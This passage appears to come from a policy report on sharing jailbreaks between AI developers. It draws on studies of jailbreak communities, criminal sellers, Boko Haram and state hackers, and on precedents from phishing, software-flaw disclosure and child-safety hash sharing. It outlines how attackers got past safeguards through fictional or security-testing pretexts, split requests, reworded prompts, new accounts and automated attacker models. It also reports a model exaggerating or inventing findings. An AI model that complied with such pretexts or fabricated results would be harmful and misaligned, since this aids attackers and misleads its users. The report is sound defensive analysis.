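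If that survey is typical, counts of jailbreak attempts mostly reflect curious users. On a service with 100 million regular users, 25 million would have tried a jailbreak. If 10,000 of those were criminals, they would make up 0.04% of that group.

Ordinary users also don't seem to try much harder when safeguards improve. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from public collections and found about 110,000 jailbreak attempts, a third of them successful. The attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. In June 2023 the chatbots' answers became less toxic, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to OpenAI's models, but users' prompts stayed about as complex as before.

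The study is limited as evidence about dangerous people because it defines jailbreaks by toxicity. Creo and colleagues counted an attempt whenever the user's side of the conversation was toxic, and a success when the answer was toxic too. An exchange of insults would count as a successful jailbreak under this definition, but a polite request for help with a nerve agent would not even count as an attempt.

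### A few authors and many readers

People who copy jailbreaks depend on the people who write them. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific account shared 36 over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

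Jailbreak writing was less concentrated than transmission in some epidemics, where about a fifth of patients cause about four fifths of infections. The 28 persistent accounts made up 3.5% of all accounts and contributed around 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. Accounts that posted once contributed up to 45%. A developer that watched only the persistent accounts would have missed most of the prompts.

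Jailbreak use is probably much more concentrated. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in late 2023, but Shen and colleagues found only 183 accounts that had posted jailbreaks there, roughly one for every 74 members. By May 2025 the forum had about 141,000 users, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025).

Most jailbreaks also did not spread. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 clusters. They call these clusters "communities", though the members are prompts rather than people. The table gives averages for small and large clusters.

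| | Fewer than nine prompts | Larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all clusters | 91% | 9% |
| Forums and sites reached | 2 | 7 |
| Accounts that shared them | 2 | 24 |
| Time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, and the rest soon disappear. If so, a fix for a dozen popular clusters of prompts could stop a large share of the attackers who copy prompts. But neither study counted how many people used each prompt, so the comparison with epidemics remains a reasonable guess.

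Developers that monitored Reddit and Discord would have had some time to act, because prompts first appeared there an average of 23 days before they reached the prompt-sharing websites. But one cluster of prompts circulated on Discord for 109 days before it reached the websites and 142 days before it reached Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. Other jailbreakers want an audience, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many publish on X because developers' reward schemes would forbid them to disclose their findings. Some of them might report to an exchange first if it let them take credit later.

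### How long a public jailbreak lasts

In 2023, an effective jailbreak could keep working for months. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate of about 71% of the tested prompts to below 10%. This fix was easy to get around, since changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

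The slow change that *JailbreaksOverTime* found also dates from 2023. Over nine months without retraining, its detector went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5%. The data came partly from users' votes on a website that collected jailbreaks. Those users were not trying to beat this detector, so the figures probably understate how quickly prompts would change if several developers used the detector.

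By the end of 2024 public jailbreaks had become much less durable. Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining that methods for the commercial models were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. The earlier figure of 240 days measures how long jailbreaks stayed online, not how long they worked, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too large to be explained by that difference. In 2026 the methods were becoming more elaborate, and one used two companies' models together.

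Jailbreak writers had been adapting all along. In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Creo and colleagues found that the complexity of jailbreaks stayed stable. The two results can be reconciled if a few writers adapt their prompts and everyone else copies them. In that case, a shared fix would stop most copyists until a writer posted a replacement, and its value would depend on how long that took.

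### People who sell access

From 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised unrestricted chatbots under names such as WormGPT. Hughes and colleagues call these products "Dark AI" and found plenty of interest in them but little sign that they were useful. Most posts asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. When one well-known service closed, its apparent developers wrote that it was nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. The service ran on GPT-J-6B, an old open-weight model.

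Hughes and colleagues cite a study that Lin and others carried out in 2023 of 212 services selling jailbroken access. All 212 ran on only eight underlying systems, an average of 26 services per system. If one of those systems belonged to a company that could fix it, a single fix might have disrupted dozens of services at once. But many sellers have moved to open-weight models, which a company can't fix once people have downloaded them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings on three criminal forums that mentioned a total of 61 uncensored open-weight models. Nearly two thirds of the listings promoted finished applications. In the rest, skilled users explained how to build one at home.

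A Microsoft lawsuit describes one such business. In early 2025 the company accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft, some members wrote software that got past the safeguards, others adapted and resold it, and customers used it to make images that included fake sexual pictures of celebrities. The same service supplied many customers, who did not need to know how to jailbreak a model. The defendants Microsoft named lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation, and members of the group began blaming one another online.

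Faster fixes can hurt a seller even if the seller always recovers. Suppose a jailbreak works for seven days and the seller then needs two days to repair it. Customers have access 78% of the time. If sharing between developers cuts the seven days to one, customers have access 33% of the time, and the seller has to make repairs three times as often. A seller who can switch customers to another company's model in an hour loses almost nothing, so the other companies would need the fix too.

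Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking sellers' prices as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. In 2023 one seller charged a dollar for a fake nude picture, or 80 cents each for orders of ten or more. If prices for such services didn't rise after developers began sharing fixes, that would suggest the sharing wasn't helping much. A price rise would be harder to interpret, because it could also come from higher demand.

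### Criminals who don't need a jailbreak

Much criminal use of AI involves nothing a chatbot would refuse. On the forums, people who could already program gained the most, and they mainly wanted help with ordinary code. Beginners got little from chatbots and preferred ready-made hacking scripts, which were cheaper and known to work. Many forum users took up Claude for programming in early 2026, but they mostly used it to write the generic software that any business needs. Other popular uses were filling websites with text to earn advertising money, writing e-books and running romance scams.

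OpenAI described a more serious case in October 2025. After ChatGPT refused to write malware for Russian-speaking criminals, they asked it for pieces of code that were harmless separately and assembled them afterwards. They didn't use a jailbreak, so the only useful information OpenAI could have shared with other developers was about the accounts.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are working because they make it harder for beginners to misuse AI on a large scale. That seems right for this population, but we can infer less from it about what would happen as models improve. A chatbot that can do the whole job is worth much more effort to jailbreak than one that saves a competent programmer an hour.

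### An armed group with a training programme

The most detailed evidence on a violent group comes from *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* (July 2026), by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. It concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in northeast Nigeria. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but most of the AI use the interviewees described took place in 2024.

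Both of the group's main factions used AI to plan attacks, repair weapons, improve explosives and review battles. Interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, travelled to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. They brought laptops, set up accounts and taught people how to prompt and jailbreak. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes an account of trainers using a projector to show attendees how it worked.

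The factions then set up their own AI teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the restriction as a way for leaders to keep oversight.

Many of the questions needed no jailbreak. AI models would not normally refuse to give advice on logistics or vehicle repair, and they apparently didn't refuse some dangerous questions either. One former member told Juelich, as quoted by ADF Magazine, that you could ask how to build a bomb "and then it tells you how". That may be a boast, but ASIS International reports that Tech Against Terrorism found AI models refused only 57% of prompts taken from real terrorism cases.

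When a model did refuse, one commander said, the teams could claim that the details were for a film or something similar. If that failed, they could try another company's model or ask the foreign trainers for help. If a developer blocked an account, or using it became risky, they switched to another account. Former members described the safeguards as manageable.

Former members of the group described stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but this evidence depends on what they remember and chose to tell. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Some results were poor. One faction used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, as in a film they had seen. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

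The study also does not test whether the same methods would work on current safeguards. The companies say theirs have improved a great deal since 2024, and the tests of deployed models support this for some companies. A film pretext taught to dozens of people at once is a good target for a shared fix, because they would all lose it on the same day. But if only American developers shared the fix, attackers could still use DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro model was vulnerable to nearly every low-skill attack in FAR.AI's tests. The trainers could also supply a new pretext, perhaps remotely, since some of the training took place online.

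In the three-group example, Boko Haram's teams look like adapters who could do as much harm as experts. They didn't invent their methods, but they had outside help and kept trying. Their small size may make them vulnerable. If a faction depends on a team of 20 at most, developers that shared information about its accounts, devices and payments might cut off the whole organisation, whereas a fix for its favourite pretext would block only one method.

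### State teams and a pretext that keeps returning

Almost all public information about state teams comes from the developers that caught them. In November 2025 Google described a hacker linked to China who had asked Gemini for help exploiting a computer system. Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal game in which people break into practice systems, and got useful answers. The hacker went on to make the same claim in many requests, including ones about phishing and other software. Google also reported that an Iranian group had posed as students working on a university project.

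Anthropic has reported that two quite different attackers used a similar pretext. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, while claiming to be testing networks for clients. In November it reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. The group had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic detected this second campaign in mid-September, so the pretext still worked weeks after the company had publicly described a version of it.

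The likely reason is that real security testers make the same claim every day. Suppose that for every attacker who claims to be testing a client's network, 1,000 honest users say the same, and a classifier rejects 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It would turn away about 50 honest users for each attacker. Sharing this pretext between developers would add little, because they all know it already. They lack a way to check the claim, and information about the accounts and targets involved would help more with that than another example of the prompt.

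It is also unclear how much the state group gained. Hughes and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's account, the group used AI to run ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale rather than to invent new ones. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings.

None of these pretexts required much skill, which is surprising for government hackers. They may not have bothered with anything better because a plain lie was enough, or teams with better methods may not get caught. Both are probably true to some extent, but published reports can't show how many teams with better methods there are.

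### Models that jailbreak other models

Dividing attackers into authors and copyists assumes that adapting a blocked jailbreak takes skill. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a page of instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without human help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the targets, gave such answers to only two of the requests.

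A copyist with a program like this could replace a blocked prompt without understanding why it had failed. If half the copyists in the three-group example became as hard to stop as adapters, sharing would stop 64% of attempts instead of 89%. But it would still reduce harm by 20%, compared with 24% before, because copyists did little of the harm to begin with. The larger danger is that adapters might start to perform like expert teams.

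Some differences between attackers remain even with automation. An automated search makes many failed attempts, which a developer that monitors accounts can notice. A novice with such a program therefore needs a supply of accounts, while an expert who can test ideas privately may send only a few suspicious messages. The attacking models in the experiment mostly used strategies from their instructions, which suggests that a defence trained on known strategies would still catch many of their attempts. Developers could also train their models to refuse the role of attacker. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped attacking during the experiment once it recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded, but it is an open-weight model, so anyone could retrain a copy to continue.

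There is little sign so far that ordinary criminals work this way. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to automate a criminal business, and no market for such services on the forums they studied.

### Where blocked attackers went

The forums provide the best evidence that people switch models when one becomes harder to jailbreak. As jailbreaks for the commercial services became scarce after late 2024, users began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models that they could run at home. Many users also reported that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American models.

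Hughes and colleagues describe the models that people run at home as slower, much less useful and demanding on hardware. The commercial safeguards must therefore have prevented some harm even among people who switched away from commercial models. How much is unknown, because a forum shows what people discuss but not how many of them gave up.

Other attackers stayed with the same company and changed accounts. The forums have an active trade in chatbot accounts and in help with evading bans, much like the earlier trade in social media accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer abandoned each account after one conversation about one small improvement to the code, so a ban would have made almost no difference.

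Some attackers use several companies' models, whether or not one has blocked them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Chinese-speaking phishing group had used ChatGPT while looking into DeepSeek for further automation. When one model refused a request, Boko Haram's teams tried the next. A fix at one company may not stop such attackers, because they can use another company's model.

These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. Two developers could estimate the rate by comparing accounts, with suitable privacy protections. Suppose one of them bans 1,000 people in a month, and 150 of those open an account with the other in the following month. If 50 out of 1,000 similar users who weren't banned did the same, then about 100 of the banned users, or 10%, probably moved because of the ban. The estimate would miss anyone who signed up under a new identity or downloaded an open-weight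 model, so the true figure would be higher.

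## Evidence from phishing, software flaws and child-safety data sharing

Banks, software companies and social networks were sharing data about attacks long before anyone proposed sharing jailbreaks. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) noted in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* that people widely considered sharing important but had done little to measure its benefits. The best measurements concern fake bank websites.

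### Fake sites that the responsible company missed

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends emails that link to a copy of a bank's website, then collects the passwords people type into it. Many banks hire a take-down company, which finds these copies and persuades web hosts to remove them. In 2007 the take-down companies did not share their lists of phishing sites with one another. If company B found a site imitating one of company A's clients, A might never hear of it, and B had no contract to get it removed.

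*Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks* (Moore, 2008) uses this gap to estimate what sharing would have achieved. Moore obtained the lists of two take-down companies, combined them with other sources, and tracked how long each phishing site stayed online. The table covers sites that appeared from October to December 2007 and imitated the two companies' clients.

| What the responsible company knew | Company A: sites | Average lifetime | Company B: sites | Average lifetime |
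|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company found the site | 2,267 | 13 hours | 1,540 | 16 hours |
| The company found it before others did | 395 | 39 hours | 443 | 26 hours |
| Others found it first | 2,225 | 51 hours | 80 | 31 hours |
| The company never found it | 2,219 | 112 hours | 115 | 43 hours |

Company A missed 31% of the sites imitating its clients and was late in finding another 31%. The sites it found, whether promptly or late, lasted 32 hours on average, compared with 112 hours for those it missed. Of the missed sites, 12.5% lasted more than a week, compared with 3.2% of those it found.

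Company B missed only 5%, probably in part because its clients were smaller. A alone found about three quarters of the fake sites when one of its clients had fewer than ten, but around 30% when a client had more than 1,000. Sharing would therefore have helped the most heavily attacked banks most.

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, extended the comparison to six months. In *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Clayton wrote that a site lasted about five days longer if the responsible company never knew of it, and two days longer if the company found out late. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, estimated that sharing would have cut the total time fake sites spent online by 58% for A's banks and 22% for B's.

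### How close this comes to a test of sharing

The comparison is unusually informative because the same company was working for the same banks in both cases, but knew about some sites and not others. However, nobody assigned the sites at random. The ones A missed might have been on web hosts that ignore complaints, in which case A could not have removed them quickly even if it had known about them. Clayton's figures for another company, whose brand phishers had imitated, make this less likely. Among fake sites on free hosting services, the 240 that the company knew about lasted 4 hours on average, and the 155 it did not know about lasted 115 hours.

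Sites that vanish quickly also introduce a bias. Half of the sites known only to A had already gone when Moore's monitoring began. A similar site that A missed might have vanished before anyone else listed it, and so be absent from the data. This makes the sites A missed look longer-lived than they were. Sites that stay up for weeks create a bias in the other direction, because A had more time to find them and they raise the average lifetime of the sites it knew about.

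The larger omission is that Moore measured how long sites lasted but not displacement, meaning whether criminals who lost one site put up another. Moore's formula for victims gives some idea of how much this matters. It assumes that a site catches 8.5 people before anyone detects it and another 8.5 for each day it stays up. A site that lasts 112 hours catches about 48 people, while one that lasts 14 hours, Moore's estimate for a site that A hears about promptly, catches about 13. A criminal would need three or four of the short-lived sites to catch as many people as one long-lived site. That may be easy for an organised gang, but it is still more work than before.

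The estimates of how much money sharing would have saved assume that criminals would have carried on exactly as before. Moore and Clayton multiplied the number of victims by $572, the research firm Gartner's estimate of the average loss. On that basis, a lack of sharing accounted for $163 million of the $276 million at risk at A's banks over six months, but only $3.5 million of $32 million at B's.

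### Companies that knew and did not act

The rock-phish gang, which was responsible for about half of all phishing, created a natural experiment. Each of its web domains could imitate up to 25 banks at once, so getting one domain suspended protected every bank it imitated. Companies A and B tracked the gang's domains continuously but tried to remove them only when the gang was attacking one of their clients.

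| Whose clients the gang was attacking | Days | Average lifetime of new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company's | 30 | 141 hours |
| Only A's | 22 | 43 hours |
| Only B's | 24 | 48 hours |
| Both companies' | 16 | 41 hours |

The domains lasted about three times as long on days when neither company had a client to protect. Most of those days were in December, so holidays may explain some of the difference. Moore suggests that the banks then under attack, and the firms they had hired, did not know about many of the domains on A's and B's lists.

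If so, sharing the lists would have helped those banks. But A and B already had the information and didn't use it because nobody was paying them to act. An AI developer could leave a shared jailbreak unfixed for the same reason.

### Why the companies kept their lists private

Take-down companies advertised the completeness of their lists, so sharing them meant losing a selling point. In reply to Clayton's post, Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, wrote that finding phishing sites takes a lot of investment. He argued that if the best companies had to give the results to weaker competitors, they would leave the business and the banks would be worse off. A commenter from another company, PhishLabs, explained that take-down firms often get their data from internet providers under contracts that forbid sharing it.

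In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing*, Moore answered Olson's objection by proposing a members' club. Members would send their full lists of phishing sites to a trusted third party, which would combine them and pass them on immediately. An auditor would then work out who had helped whom. If member A found 200 sites imitating member B's clients that B had missed, and B found 100 imitating A's, B would pay A a finder's fee for the 100-site difference. To catch members who falsely claimed to have found a site themselves, the third party could plant a few invented addresses in the combined list.

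A reader objected that a company could set up phishing sites and then charge its competitors for finding them. A fee for each shared jailbreak would be even easier to abuse, since a developer could reword one technique a hundred times and charge for each version. The auditor would have to count distinct techniques, which is much harder than counting web addresses.

Moore later tried and failed to persuade the companies to share, according to Harvard Magazine. There is therefore only an estimate of how sharing would have affected phishing.

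Antivirus companies had faced the same choice and decided to share. At first they competed over whose product recognised the most viruses, and magazines ran tests comparing them. Since the early 1990s they have exchanged samples of suspicious programs, and each company writes its own detection rule, or signature, from the sample. By 2008 they regarded refusing to share as very bad manners. They also kept the group small and admitted only companies that had shown they could contribute, which annoyed newcomers.

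This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for sharing jailbreaks, because competitors exchange a harmful example and each builds its own defences from it. Moore does not estimate how many infections the sharing prevented. The companies still compete on price and support, and the arrangement has lasted a long time, which suggests that they find it worthwhile.

### How many threats do several defenders face?

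Many organisations now buy or exchange "threat intelligence", mostly lists of internet addresses, web domains and harmful files. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues call it entirely reasonable to think that knowing about current threats should help people defend themselves against future attacks. How well sharing this information works depends on whether the threats on one organisation's list ever reach another organisation.

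In *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), Thomas, Amira and colleagues tested this with six Google services, among them Gmail, YouTube and a system that checks whether a visitor is human. Over two weeks in April 2015, the services recorded abuse from 45 million internet addresses. Thomas and colleagues calculated how much abuse each service could have blocked if it had acted on the addresses the others had reported.

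The average was 14%, but the figure reached 43% for fake accounts and was at most 13% for Gmail spam. Most criminals did not use each hijacked computer for every kind of abuse that paid, though Thomas and colleagues had thought they might.

The reports were also hard to act on. Internet providers keep giving devices new addresses, so 66% of the abusive addresses were active for only one day. A service that acted on a report the next day could block an innocent person who now had the old address. Even on the day of the abuse, 62% of abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, for instance because the owner of a hijacked computer was still using it. Thomas and colleagues therefore advise using a report as one input to a classifier rather than blocking the address outright. They also found that the busiest 1% of addresses produced between 48% and 82% of the abuse, depending on the service,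 so an exchange could concentrate on those.

The 14% figure is probably too low as a guide to jailbreaks. The six services faced different kinds of abuse, whereas people who misuse one chatbot could use a competing chatbot for the same purpose. But all six belonged to one company, and rivals would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as abuse.

Two leading paid threat-intelligence services and four free ones rarely contained the same information, according to a comparison described in Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* (2020). *A different cup of TI*, the study behind that report, found that when both paid services listed an item, the second did so about a month after the first, on average, which is far too late for an internet address that changes hands within a day. In interviews, customers seemed less concerned about poor coverage than about saving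 their analysts' time.

A large sharing community may still collect little new information. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 members and was the largest volunteer sharing community known at the time. The coalition mostly collected information that the security industry already had.

Overlap was higher for phishing. In Moore's data, more than one source had found 37% of the known sites imitating A's clients and 24% of those imitating B's. Of the rock-phish domains, 61% were known to both companies.

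When lists overlap little, sharing them can be very valuable or nearly useless. A's list was missing thousands of sites that were attacking A's own clients, so A stood to gain a lot from other lists. Most of the addresses that sent spam to Gmail were not attacking the other Google services, so warning those services would have achieved little. Comparing the lists doesn't show which situation applies. With jailbreaks, a developer can find out by trying the shared example on its own model, several times and in several wordings.

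### Publishing a flaw and reporting it privately

Records of software flaws allow a rough comparison between private reports and publication. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data on programs downloaded to 11 million computers. They looked for files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any of those files had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before publication, including 11 for which the early attacks were previously unknown.

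These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, ranging from 19 days to 30 months, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

Harm may have increased less than 100,000-fold after publication, because many of the later attacks would have reached computers whose owners had installed a fix, and the few early attacks may have had more valuable targets. The study also covers only flaws that eventually became public, so it cannot show how long attackers keep using the rest. But it suggests that a small group can exploit a secret flaw for most of a year, and that many more people exploit it once they know about it.

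Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, studied how the method of disclosure affects that second stage by comparing attacks on flaws that researchers published in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. They found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. However, researchers chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

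An analysis that Moore cites found that software makers fixed flaws faster when they were reported privately through CERT/CC than when they were posted on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. This is evidence against the argument, made by people who favour full disclosure, that it forces software makers to act. Moore attributes the faster fixes to CERT/CC's better relationship with software makers. Some of the gap may instead come from researchers going public because a company had already been slow.

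A calculation with mostly invented numbers separates the harm of publishing a jailbreak from the benefit of telling developers privately. In it, ten attackers each use a secret jailbreak once a day. Publishing it would raise the total to 1,000 uses a day, and developers take five days to fix a jailbreak after they hear of it.

- If nobody reports the jailbreak for 312 days, attackers use it 3,120 times.
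- If someone publishes it immediately, they use it 5,000 times before the fixes are ready.
- If someone reports it privately to every developer, they use it 50 times.

Private notice is by far the best option here, and immediate publication is worse than silence. But if a developer ignores the private report, the ten attackers could keep using the jailbreak on that developer's model for the full 312 days. Publishing would then reduce misuse if it got the developer to fix the jailbreak within about three days. A threat to publish may therefore do more good than publishing, provided the developer believes it.

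Publication also helps less with jailbreaks than with software flaws. When a flaw in an office program becomes public, thousands of system administrators can switch off the affected feature while they wait for a fix. Only the developer can change the safeguards on a chatbot that it runs itself, although businesses that build products on the model can add their own filters.

The private period does little harm when attackers do not know about the flaw, since outsiders seldom rediscover one within a few months. It does more harm to people outside the group that gets the warning. Some security firms buy information about flaws from researchers and tell the affected software maker and their own paying customers at the same time. Moore cites an analysis by Kannan and Telang which found that this arrangement falls short of the best outcome for society, because everyone else cannot protect themselves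 in time. A jailbreak exchange limited to a few large developers would likewise leave smaller developers unable to protect themselves in time.

### Lists of known images

To stop the spread of child sexual abuse images, companies that host photographs and videos share hashes of known images. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from an image. A company compares the hash of every new upload with the shared list, so companies rarely need to exchange the images themselves.

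With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so the match fails. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Microsoft's BinaryShield applies a similar idea to prompts.

In its *Annual transparency report 2025*, the Tech Coalition, an industry body with 60 member companies, lists exchanges of hashes and keywords, along with a project to make different video-hashing systems work together.

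Hash matching suits images better than jailbreaks because people who trade an image want that particular image, so its entry on the list remains useful for as long as the image circulates. Someone who uses a jailbreak wants the model's answer and will readily discard the prompt. Hash matching also cannot recognise a new image, including one just made with AI, until a person or a classifier has identified it and added it to the list.

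A match stops one copy of an image from spreading, but it does not show whether the uploader gave up or went to a site that doesn't check.

### Signals about people who change platform

People who abuse children online often use several services, for instance by meeting a child in a game and continuing on a private messaging app, so each company sees only part of what happens. In August 2023, after a two-year pilot, the Tech Coalition launched Lantern, a programme through which companies share "signals", such as a suspect's account details or the address of a web page.

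The *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 participating companies, three of them financial institutions. Eight of the 31, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, had joined but were not yet contributing regularly. Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025:

| Type of signal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 | 3% |
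| Account information | 6,941 | 1% |

Companies therefore already share AI prompts through Lantern, though prompts are a small part of what they share. Account information, which is the most directly useful for following a person from one service to another, is even rarer.

The number of actions companies took in response to these signals fell sharply from the year before, according to figures in the 2025 report and the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

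| Action taken against | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images and other content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The total fell by 68%, from about 244,000 to 77,000. Companies shared nearly as many signals in 2025 as in all the years before, so a shortage of signals does not explain the fall. One large clean-up in 2024 may have inflated that year's figures, members may have received more signals about things they had already removed, or they may have counted differently. A fall in abuse is also possible but would be hard to prove. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* gives the 2025 numbers for web addresses and content the other way round, so the figures need some care.

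The 2024 figures exclude actions by the company that shared the signal. This is sensible because it isolates what other companies did with the information. But the figures still measure activity rather than harm. A ban counts as one action whether the person opens a new account the same evening or never comes back.

BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that offenders may be drawn to smaller platforms, including some outside the United States and Europe, because these platforms have fewer staff to look for them. Lantern can help these companies decide what to examine first, but they still need people to investigate each signal before acting on it.

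Skipping that investigation can harm innocent people. BSR points out that a signal loses context as it passes from one company to another, and that a mistake does more damage when several companies repeat it. If AI developers shared information about accounts, several of them could wrongly ban a security researcher whose prompts look like an attacker's. Sharing only the prompts would largely avoid this risk.

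### Which cases most resemble jailbreaks

The table ranks the cases from most to least like sharing jailbreaks, taking into account how easily attackers can alter the shared item, whether they can go elsewhere, and how quickly defenders act.

| Shared item | Can attackers alter it cheaply? | Where can they go instead? | How quickly do defenders act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of a harmful program | Yes | Less protected computers | Quickly, though each company has to write its own signature |
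| Phishing site | Yes, by setting up a new one | Another web host or another bank | Often within a day, if someone is paying them |
| Offender's account | Yes, by opening a new one | Another platform | After an investigation, if they have the staff |
| Abusive internet address | It usually changes within a day anyway | Another hijacked computer | Often too late |
| Software flaw | No, a proper fix removes it | Another flaw, or computers without the fix | After the maker writes a fix and users install it |
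| Known image | Only with some effort | Sites that don't check | Automatically, when someone uploads it |

The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle. Samples of harmful programs come first because they are the only item in the table that defenders use mainly to learn to recognise variants. Phishing comes second and has much better measurements. Known images are the least similar to jailbreaks, so although hash matching runs smoothly, it is weak evidence that sharing jailbreaks would work.

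In every case, a shared item helps only if the defender that receives it acts while attackers are still using it. The rock-phish domains stayed up when the companies that knew about them had no reason to act. Many of the reports about internet addresses were out of date after a day. Lantern's members exchanged a huge number of signals in 2025 but acted on far fewer accounts and web addresses than the year before.

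If attackers would use a jailbreak evenly over L days, and a developer takes d days to block it, sharing can prevent at most 1 − d/L of its use on that developer's model. For a jailbreak that attackers would use for four weeks, a fix after one day prevents up to 96% of the use, and a fix after three weeks prevents up to 25%. If an exchange delivered the report a day sooner, each figure would rise by less than four percentage points. If the developer cut its own response time from three weeks to one, the maximum would rise from 25% to 75%.

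## How AI developers share jailbreaks today

Six American companies agreed in March 2025 to share jailbreaks with one another. They have published what they may share, but not how quickly each fixes a jailbreak after receiving it. Outside researchers have no such arrangement, and their findings often reach only one developer.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make up the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share three kinds of information:

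- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as details of people trying to manipulate a model or break into it
- worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help develop a biological weapon

Sharing is voluntary and is meant to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak useful only for romance scams or fake nude pictures would probably fall outside that purpose.

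The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A member can use a competitor's jailbreak to improve its own safeguards, test its models or generate training data that closes a known gap. It presumably can't use the jailbreak in advertising against the competitor.

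According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories", among other things. If these are large collections of prompts, they could be more useful than single reports. The Forum also used the shared information to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

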